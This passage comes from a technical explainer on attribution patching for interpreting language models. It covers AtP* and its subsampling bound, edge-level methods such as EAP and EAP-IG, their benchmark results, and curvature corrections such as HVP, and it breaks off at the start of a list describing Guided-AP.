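A stands out, but C also gets a sizeable estimate by accident, because A was in only one of the three runs with C and in two of the three without it. Such imbalances average out over more runs. Each run also provides information about every node, so the method can cover far more nodes than anyone could patch individually.

### What happens when nodes interact

The example assumes that the effects of nodes patched together add up, an assumption that backup heads violate. To see how much such violations matter, Kramár and colleagues add an interaction term for each pair of nodes, equal to the change beyond the sum of their separate effects when a patch includes both.

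When a set contains n, each other node is also in it with probability p, and brings its own effect plus its interaction with n. When the set doesn't contain n, the other node brings only its own effect. Interactions among the other nodes are equally likely in both groups of runs, so they cancel in the subtraction:

expected estimate = true effect of n + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other nodes)

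The estimate is right on average if there are no interactions. Otherwise, its bias is p times the sum of the interactions. A small p reduces this bias, but the sum can include terms for millions of nodes.

Suppose a neuron has a true effect of 0.10 and its interactions with other nodes add up to −10, an average of only −0.000002 per node in a model with five million neuron nodes. At p = 0.01, the expected estimate is 0.10 − 0.01 × 10 = 0, so the neuron looks unimportant however many runs the researcher makes. At p = 0.001, the expected estimate is 0.09, but the neuron appears in a tenth as many runs, so the same precision takes about ten times the compute.

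Such interactions are plausible because, at p = 0.01, each set would contain about 50,000 of the five million neurons, and patching that many could damage the answer so much that patching one more makes little difference. A researcher who suspects this can repeat the sampling with another value of p. If the estimates shift consistently with p, that suggests interactions, since random noise should not produce a consistent shift.

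### Testing for a large missed effect

Kramár and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a node's true effect is at least some threshold θ in size. Rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The usual null hypothesis, that the effect is zero, would not provide such evidence, because failing to reject it may only mean that there were too few runs.

The AtP* paper calls this form of null hypothesis unconventional, but other fields routinely use it under the name "equivalence testing". *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) discusses its use in approving generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that a copy is practically equivalent to the original.

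For each node, the check calculates:

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

standard error = √(s₁²/m₁ + s₀²/m₀)

Here m₁ is the number of runs that patched the node and s₁ is the standard deviation of their results; m₀ and s₀ are the same quantities for the other runs. A large t means the estimate is far below θ relative to its standard error. Welch's t-test converts t into a p-value, the probability of getting a t at least this large if the true effect were exactly θ.

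Welch's t-test doesn't assume that the two groups of runs have equal variance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends it whenever the groups differ in size, and at p = 0.01 one group is 99 times as big as the other.

An effect of size θ could have either sign, so the check uses the sign of the estimate. This gives the larger p-value, which makes the null hypothesis harder to reject. Lakens describes the same practice for equivalence tests, which check both signs and report only the larger p-value.

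Suppose the researcher makes 10,000 runs at p = 0.01, and 100 of them include a certain node. The average change in the loss is 0.53 with the node and 0.50 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimated effect is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.0201. The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold θ | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.007 |
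| 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.0004 |

Raising the threshold θ lowers the p-value, so each confidence level has a lowest θ that the test rejects. For this node, that θ is 0.056 at 90% confidence, 0.078 at 99% and 0.094 at 99.9%.

To cover all the unverified nodes, Kramár and colleagues find the lowest θ at which the largest of the nodes' p-values is small enough. This gives the same answer as computing a bound for each node and taking the highest.

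Two details in the paper could mislead someone who implements the check. The appendix describes a search for the largest such θ, but the main text correctly uses the lowest, since any higher threshold would pass too. The printed formula for the standard deviation also subtracts the squared average once instead of once per run. For the three runs that include A in the four-node example, the printed version gives 1.11 instead of 0.17. This error loosens the bound, which wastes runs but doesn't create false confidence.

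### Why the largest p-value needs no correction

Running thousands of tests usually requires a stricter threshold for each one. If a researcher tested 1,000 nodes that had no effect, at a 1% false positive rate, about ten would appear to have an effect by chance. The researcher would then almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that at least one node matters, because a single false positive is enough to support that claim.

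The AtP* check supports the opposite kind of claim, that every unverified node is below θ, and it requires every test to reject its null hypothesis. Suppose one of 85,000 unverified nodes has an effect of θ or more. The check can go wrong only if that node's test wrongly rejects its null hypothesis, which happens at most 1% of the time if the test's assumptions hold. The other 84,999 tests can only block the conclusion, so they don't raise this error rate. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) likewise argues for leaving the standard unchanged because the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the combined null hypothesis by mistake.

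The combined test can be far stricter than its nominal level. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if two independent null hypotheses are both true, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is the error rate squared, or 0.01% for two tests at 1%.

With many nodes, the same caution makes the bound loose. Even if 85,000 nodes all had no effect, the largest estimate among them would typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero by chance, and the 99% bound adds about 2.3 more. With the standard error of 0.02 from the example, the bound for the whole group would be about 0.14, compared with 0.05 for a single node whose estimate was zero. Halving the group's bound would take about four times as many runs.

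### The check on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues illustrated the check on Pythia-12B, applying it to every node outside the top 1,024 AtP* estimates (K = 1,024). They plotted bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence as the number of runs grew. Because they had also measured the true effects, they could compare each bound with the largest effect that AtP* had missed.

In the plot for a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed a node with a fairly large effect, and the bound fell to about the size of that effect fairly early. More runs can't properly push the bound below the effect of a missed node. In the plot for a distribution, AtP* had missed no node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs.

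A bound that stops falling suggests that a node with an effect of about that size remains. The researcher can then patch the node with the highest individual bound to check whether it matters. But if they remove that node from the group and recalculate the bound from the same runs, the 99% guarantee no longer strictly holds. Repeating this removes the important nodes with high estimates but can leave behind an important node whose estimate was low by chance. Recalculating the bound from a fresh set of runs avoids this problem.

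The check gives one bound for the whole group and does not change the individual estimates. Later methods correct those estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses a reliability score to flag components for correction, and Zhang and colleagues use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

### Why it is cheaper for a distribution

Verifying 1,024 nodes on a single prompt pair takes 1,024 passes, so a check with 10,000 runs would take almost ten times as much compute. At p = 0.01, those runs would still patch each node only about 100 times.

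On the 120 pairs of the IOI distribution, verifying the same number of nodes takes 1,024 × 120 = 122,880 passes. The check can spread its 10,000 runs over the pairs, so it takes about a twelfth of the work. Results may vary more between runs when the prompts also vary, and the check would then need more runs to reach the same precision. In the Pythia-12B illustration, Kramár and colleagues found that the check took substantially less compute than verification for the distribution.

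### When the bound can mislead

Besides additivity, the test assumes that the results within each group of runs roughly follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true. For a single prompt pair, we would also expect it under additivity, because each result is then the sum of many small contributions. One very large effect would make the distribution less normal by shifting a small share of the runs a long way. This is a good reason to draw the random sets only from the unverified nodes, as the paper's introduction describes, although its pseudocode draws from all nodes.

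Skewed effects are a greater danger on a distribution. Imagine a node that raises the loss by 6 on one of the 120 pairs and does nothing on the others, for an average effect of 0.05. If 100 runs include the node, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses the pair that matters. The data would then show no effect, and a test with a nominal error rate of 1% could easily wrongly rule the node out. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap as a more reliable alternative to Welch's test. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. It takes more compute, and it can't recover an effect that never appeared in those runs.

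Even a correct bound over a distribution of prompt pairs applies only to a node's average effect, so a node can have large effects on individual pairs and still fall within the bound if those effects cancel out. A researcher who cares about particular pairs has to run the check on each of them separately, which takes more compute.

Redundancy causes a different problem, because an accurate bound can still mislead. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the right answer, so that both have a true effect of zero, but patching both raises the loss by 1.0. At p = 0.01, the two heads appear in the same set only about once in 10,000 runs, and the interaction adds just 0.01 to each head's expected estimate. The check would correctly show that neither head matters alone, but a researcher who therefore left both out of a circuit would lose the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate effects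 for single components don't establish that a circuit is faithful when its parts are patched together.

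## How was the method extended to connections between components?

Patching a head can show that it matters, but not which later components use its output. To find out, researchers patch the connections between components, called edges. A component's input is the residual stream, and an edge is the part of that input that comes from one earlier component. To patch an edge, a researcher replaces that part with its value from the other prompt in one later component's input, while every other component still receives the original output.

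GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but far more edges. Each head has three inputs, for its query, key and value, so a layer has 36 head inputs. In the first layer, they read only the starting vector. Each later layer has 13 more components to read from, so the number of sources rises from 1 to 14 and eventually to 144, which adds up to 870 over the 12 layers:

- edges into heads: 36 × 870 = 31,320
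- edges into MLP layers: 13 + 26 + ... + 156 = 1,014
- edges into the final output: 157

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between components, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). At one forward pass per second, patching each edge once would take about nine hours for one prompt pair. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses exact edge patching only on GPT-2, because the larger models it studies have about a million edges each.

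### The formula in the blog post

Nanda had already extended attribution patching to edges in the original post:

estimated effect of an edge = (clean output − corrupted output of the earlier component) · gradient at the later component's input

The gradient must measure only the influence that passes through the later component. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream that feeds only into this component, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy.

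Suppose the gradient at a head's query input is (2, −1), and the outputs of three earlier components change by (0.3, 0), (0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0). The edge estimates are 0.6, −0.2 and 0. Their sum, 0.4, is the estimate for changing the whole input at once. The edge estimates therefore split a component's attribution among its sources. A linear estimate is also more plausible for a single edge because it is a very small part of the model.

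On IOI, Nanda found that only a few edges between heads had large estimates, and the largest included some key connections in the known circuit. For example, one head that steers the name-copying heads away from the repeated name received its information mainly from three earlier heads that detect repetition. Nanda called the results somewhat messy and explored them only briefly.

### Edge attribution patching and ACDC

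*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the edge formula to find whole circuits. The paper began as a 2023 workshop paper and appeared in the BlackboxNLP workshop proceedings in November 2024. Kramár and colleagues describe the paper as concurrent with their work.

EAP estimates the effect of corrupting each edge in the clean run, averages the estimates over a set of prompt pairs, and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values. It needs no more passes than attribution patching on nodes, because each component's input is a sum. All edges entering a component therefore have the same gradient, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every edge.

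The main competitor was ACDC, an automated search that Conmy had developed with other colleagues. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. If the metric barely changes, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the reduced model. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but if a search tests each edge once, the number grows only quadratically.

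They compared the methods on IOI, on completing Python documentation strings, and on Greater-Than, where a model has to complete a date range with a later year. Researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand for each task, and the comparison used those circuits as the correct answers. Suppose a hand-found circuit contains 100 of a model's 1,000 edges, and a method's top 150 edges include 90 of them. The method has found 90% of the circuit and wrongly included 60 of the other 900 edges, or 6.7%. Plotting these two rates for every possible number of top edges gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

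EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks and the largest average. On the third, ACDC did better than EAP when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions differ from the original ones. EAP can't use this metric because KL divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero.

EAP succeeded despite inaccurate estimates. On the documentation task, which uses a small four-layer model, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the real size. The worst outliers were edges from the token and position embeddings. A method can do well on this benchmark even with badly wrong effect sizes, as long as it ranks most circuit edges above most other edges. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results on the documentation task than EAP alone, and Syed and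 colleagues recommend that combination.

### Two standards of success

The AtP* tests judge methods against measured patching effects, which can disagree with a hand-found circuit about whether a component matters. For example, the hand-found IOI circuit includes backup heads, but patching one of them alone may do almost nothing. A method that scores that head near zero would then be right by the AtP* standard but wrong by the hand-found circuit.

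When a method's circuit agrees with one that researchers found by hand, that is evidence that the method finds parts people consider important to the explanation, including parts with small individual effects. But this test only works for tasks that someone has already solved, and errors in the human work count against the method. If researchers overlooked ten real edges, a perfect method would appear to make ten mistakes. *IBCircuit* (2026) still uses this test for IOI and Greater-Than.

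Researchers can measure effects on any task where patching is computationally feasible. Comparing an estimate with these measured effects shows whether it ranks individual parts correctly, but not whether the top-ranked parts can produce the behaviour together. Faithfulness tests the latter more directly by measuring how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted.

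### An edge version of AtP*

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues work out how to apply their corrections to edges. They calculate how much compute this would take but don't test the accuracy of the result.

Edge AtP* keeps the QK fix and adds an MLP fix. An edge into a neuron passes through the neuron's activation function, so the MLP fix calculates that function exactly.

The edge version leaves out GradDrop because scoring edges separately already reveals most cancellation. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of −0.99 through one later layer. Its total effect of 0.01 looks negligible, but the edges to the output and to the later layer both get large scores. An edge leading into that head can still score near zero, although the edges leaving it show that the head is worth examining. GradDrop would also multiply much of the computation by up to (L + 1)/2,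 or 16.5 in a 32-layer model.

Edge estimates reduce the number of forward passes, but they still require one dot product per edge, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the number of components. The paper's formulas give the amount of computation for Pythia-2.8B on a 100-token prompt, with each MLP layer as one node. A forward pass takes about 2.8 billion multiplications per token.

| Method | Multiplications per token for all edges | Equivalent forward passes |
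|---|---|---|
| Edge AtP | 4 billion | 1.5 |
| With the QK fix | 137 billion | 49 |
| With the QK and MLP fixes (edge AtP*) | 163 billion | 58 |

The QK fix takes little compute for nodes because each query has only one corrupted value. It takes more for edges because every earlier component changes the query differently, and each change needs its own attention weights. Still, 58 passes is far fewer than the roughly 1.6 million needed to patch every edge between layers. The MLP fix accounts for most of the compute on very short prompts and little of it on long ones. If every neuron is a separate node, the MLP fix adds no compute, but storing all the edge estimates could take about 31 times as much space as the model's MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the best compromise between accuracy and compute isn't obvious.

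### Averaging gradients between the prompts

Hanna and colleagues responded to saturation differently. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. It measures the slope at several points between the two prompts and averages them:

EAP-IG estimate = (corrupted output − clean output) · average gradient at m blended inputs

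A blended input is a weighted mixture of the two prompts' token vectors. With m = 5, the mixtures contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt.

The earlier curve f(a) = a² shows why this helps. When a moves from 0 on the clean prompt to 4 on the corrupted one, the ordinary estimate of the change in f is 0, but the true change is 16. If a moves in proportion to the blend, its values at the five points are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The average slope of the curve at these points is 3.2, so the estimate is 4 × 3.2 = 12.8.

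Unlike the QK fix, EAP-IG samples the curvature of the whole model, but it computes no part of the model exactly. It also has to run the model on blends of words, such as "John" mixed with "Mary", that never occur in normal use. In principle, using five steps takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP. However, EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its gradient is not zero at the blended inputs, unlike at the clean input.

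Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored a circuit as (circuit's metric − corrupted metric) / (clean metric − corrupted metric). For example, a circuit scores 0.8 if its metric is 2.4, the clean metric is 3 and the corrupted metric is 0. They hoped to recover at least 85% of the behaviour with 1% to 2% of the edges.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
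| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both trail exact patching up to about 500 edges, but exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
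| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuit fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Word categories | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway and EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

On the subject–verb agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, although the circuit needed that edge. Nanda's estimates had also been poor for that layer.

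EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But its total error wasn't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true one. It did better mainly on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

The experiments also weaken the case for judging a circuit by its overlap with another. The capital–country and word-category circuits had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The word-category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit scored only 0.2 on the word-category task. Hanna and colleagues could not include AtP* because it was too recent and had no public implementation, so these results don't show whether EAP-IG handles saturation better than the QK fix.

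### Rankings on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on the same models and data. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It measures faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better, even if the circuit outperforms the full model.

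These are CMD scores for IOI and for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. The averages cover all 11 combinations of model and task:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
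| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but on CMD its lead over EAP is small and comes mostly from IOI in Qwen-2.5. The lead is larger on CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP on the benchmark's private test data. Some of that lead comes from circuits that exaggerate the full model's behaviour. In EAP-IG's highest score, 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, the circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes.

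Exact edge patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that exact patching measures each edge separately, whereas testing a circuit involves corrupting many edges together. AtP* was judged by how closely it matched exact patching, but a closer estimate of individual effects may not produce a better circuit.

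The node method's poor scores are less informative because the benchmark counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes quickly reaches the edge limit. The benchmark doesn't test AtP*.

In the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods, and the strongest built on EAP-IG and outperformed it. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both forms of EAP-IG, and a slower pruning method that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 but left CMD at 0.03. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign.

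### Comparisons from 2026

EAP-IG remains a common choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that EAP-IG outperformed the newer EAP-GP, which chooses a different path between the prompts to avoid flat regions. On IOI in a standard model, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB to test relevance patching, which changes the backward pass, as a replacement for integrated gradients.

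The claim in Syed and colleagues' title has held up less well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's kept only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so it can account for some interactions that a single set of gradients misses. ACDC may therefore be worth the extra compute when a researcher wants a small circuit that works on its own.

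*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses interactions between heads. Its method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and gradually learns which sets matter, sometimes holding later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, exact patching had given the backup heads for IOI a larger effect (0.74) than the main name-copying heads (0.14). When possible compensators were held fixed, the effect was 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the name-copying heads. Across five tasks and three models, JuntaLearner was better than EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal damages the task without damaging other tasks.

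Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do not use corrupted prompts in *Beyond Patching*. They collect gradients with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases of a task and look for directions that the gradients share. They report results comparable to or better than the EAP family's on 12 tasks, but only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

### Sparse features as nodes

The same formulas work when the nodes are features from a sparse autoencoder instead of heads or neurons. Each feature has a strength and a direction in the model's activations, so the gradient with respect to its strength is the dot product of that direction with the gradient with respect to the activations. If a feature's strength rises from 0 to 3 and this dot product is 0.2, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A feature that is inactive on both prompts gets an estimate of zero.

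Samuel Marks and colleagues developed the version of integrated gradients that blends activations, to use on circuits made of such features. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their EAP-IG but took longer, because it repeats the calculation for each layer. Kramár and colleagues suggest another use, searching for inactive features that would change the output if switched on. This could help people steer a model with narrower interventions, but they did not try it.

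Whether features make better nodes than neurons is a separate question. In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units capture a specific intermediate variable, such as the carried digit in an addition, and found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw numbers in the model's activation vectors. That test doesn't measure circuit quality, but it gives no reason to expect that switching to sparse features will by itself make attribution patching's results easier to interpret.

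## What have later studies found about its errors?

The AtP* tests scored how well each method ranked nodes and left open how far the estimates were from the true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measures that distance in five families of models, from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion. On most tasks, the researchers replaced one token of the prompt with a random one. For IOI they swapped a name. The metric was the log probability of the right token, and these are some of the median relative errors:

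| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Head outputs | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Outputs of whole MLP layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |

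This pattern matches Nanda's notebook, where the estimates were good for head outputs and poor for the residual stream. The estimates are much better for small pieces of the stream than for the whole. When the researchers split it into sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. This supports Nanda's original argument that a linear estimate works when the patch is small.

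### Adding a term for curvature

A straight-line estimate leaves out how the metric curves. The paper adds the next term of the Taylor approximation:

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature. For a single number, the extra term is half the second derivative times the square of the change. The function f(a) = a² has a second derivative of 2, so the estimate for the move from 3 to 5 becomes 12 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 16, which is exact. For the move from 0 to 4, the linear estimate is 0 and the extra term is ½ × 2 × 4² = 16, which is the full change.

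The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model, but the formula needs only its product with δ. To get that product, the researchers compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and run a second backward pass on the resulting number. They call the method HVP, for Hessian-vector product.

The remainder is at most L₃ × |δ|³ / 6, where |δ| is the size of the patch and L₃ is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes along the way, so doubling the size of a patch can make the remainder eight times as large. For big patches, a multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. This divides the limit on the remainder by K².

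The limit is less useful in practice because nobody knows L₃ exactly. The researchers estimated it from three points along each path, and the resulting limit held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of L₃ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. That fits Nanda's expectation that attribution patching gets less accurate with distance from the output, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

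The saturated attention weight from the QK fix example shows why one step may not be enough. These are the results of applying the formulas to the sigmoid:

| Attention weight | True change | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 to 0.119 | −0.880 | −0.0034 | −0.020 | −0.950 |
| 0.119 to 0.9997 | 0.880 | 1.05 | 5.05 | 0.921 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

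In the first row, the curve is so flat at the start that even its curvature there barely reflects the later drop, and the corrected estimate is still 44 times too small. In the second row, the curve bends upwards at the start and flattens later, so one step turns a reasonable estimate into one almost six times too large. Five steps bring both estimates within 8% of the correct values. The QK fix gets this part exactly right with less compute, but it applies only to queries and keys.

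### Results on whole tasks

The paper's main test looks at the five heads with the largest true effects on each task. It gives their average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
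| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Factual completion | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual completion | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

Errors on the most important heads are much larger than the median errors over all heads. The correction works well for IOI in most models but barely helps on factual completion. In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step more than doubled the error, as in the second row of the sigmoid table.

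The last column raises a doubt about the reference values. This version of integrated gradients moves one head's activation gradually between its two values, holds the rest of the run fixed, and averages the gradient over points on that path. The paper notes that with enough points, this should give the head's exact patching effect. Yet on IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 points to 35 left the error at about 18%. Either the function bends too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the estimates and the reference values don't measure quite the same thing. In the second case, no correction for curvature could remove the remaining error.

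More accurate effect sizes also barely changed the overall ranking. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of heads is in the right order and 0 when half the pairs are. Attribution patching scored from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI, where about two thirds of the pairs were in the right order, to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. One-step HVP changed these scores by at most 0.015.

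The correction did improve the estimates for some individual heads. In GPT-2 small on IOI, a head in layer 4 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Nanda had asked readers to look for this kind of false negative, and this one occurred in the model and task of the original notebook, though with a different metric.

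### A warning score for each estimate

The same calculation shows which estimates to distrust. The paper defines a reliability score:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |linear estimate|

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. For f(a) = a² and the move from 3 to 5, the score is 4 / 12 = 0.33. A score near 1 means the curvature term is about as large as the estimate. The layer-4 head scored 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

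On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of the components, and only 36% of those were that far off. It performed much better without the quarter of components that had the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. The researchers propose correcting only flagged components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with a lower threshold of 0.1, this kept 97% of the improvement using 28% of the compute.

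The score gives a separate warning for each node, which the subsampling check for AtP* doesn't do. This is useful to someone who mainly worries about false negatives. But the score comes from the curvature at the starting point, so it misses a node if the curve's slope and curvature are both zero there and the curve starts to change only later.

### Does the error come from later layers?

The researchers argue that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component. They say AtP* and other earlier fixes rely on local curvature, the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function. To test whether local curvature is enough, they compared it with the curvature of the whole network for neurons patched before the activation function. Whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature alone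 gave errors above 750%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If f is the activation function and z is its input, the chain rule splits the metric's curvature into two parts:

curvature = (metric's slope at the neuron's output) × f″(z) + (metric's curvature at that output) × f′(z)²

The first part comes from the activation function and the second from the later network. But the paper compares the total with f″(z) without multiplying f″(z) by the metric's slope. That slope varies greatly between neurons, so the correlation could be weak even if the activation function caused all the curvature. Omitting the slope could also explain the very large errors of the local correction.

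The paper's measurements are evidence against the claim for neurons. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but in Pythia-2.8B the median error of the estimate was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. The two estimates differ only in that the first treats the activation function as linear, so this local approximation accounts for most of the first estimate's error. For head outputs, the claim is true almost by definition, because no nonlinear function is applied before the output enters the residual stream.

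A fair criticism of AtP* is that neither the QK fix nor GradDrop measures the curvature of the later layers. But AtP* doesn't rely on local curvature. The QK fix computes the full change in the attention weights without using a second derivative, and GradDrop works on gradients that run through the whole network.

The researchers didn't run AtP* as Kramár and colleagues published it. They left it out of the main comparison because, they say, it works at a different granularity. A smaller comparison on Pythia-410M includes a reimplementation, which cut the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for HVP. But their description of AtP* doesn't match the original. They say that the QK fix linearises the softmax, an approximation that the real fix removes, and that GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose "activation region changes". They also list the compute as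 the same as for plain attribution patching, but GradDrop needs the equivalent of 12.5 backward passes on this 24-layer model. For heads, the test used only their outputs, where the real QK fix would change nothing. The result therefore can't show whether HVP is better than AtP*.

### When an exact measurement takes less compute

Attribution patching is fast because all the nodes share one backward pass. The paper describes HVP as sharing its two backward passes in the same way. This took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components of Pythia-410M together, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. However, sharing the second pass mixes the effects of different components. In the earlier example of a metric q × k, where both numbers go from 0 to 1, restoring either one alone has no effect. The shared calculation still gives each a correction of 0.5, because it includes their interaction.

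Computing the term for one component at a time removes the interactions, but each component then needs its own backward passes. Activation patching gives the exact answer for that component with only one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that one HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although they ran the exact measurements in batches and the HVPs one after another. The correction is most attractive when a user can accept the shared version and its interaction terms. Patching is simpler for a short list of doubtful heads.

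The multi-step version seems to help with circuits, where interactions matter anyway. On the MIB benchmark, it beat EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings.

### Correcting many estimates from a few measurements

Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that an exact measurement also reveals the error of the estimate it replaces. If other estimates have similar errors, a few measurements can improve all of them. Their method, Guided-AP, works on a single prompt pair as follows, for one layer of neurons and a budget of 256 measurements:

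1. Run attribution patching and sort the neurons by the size of their estimates.
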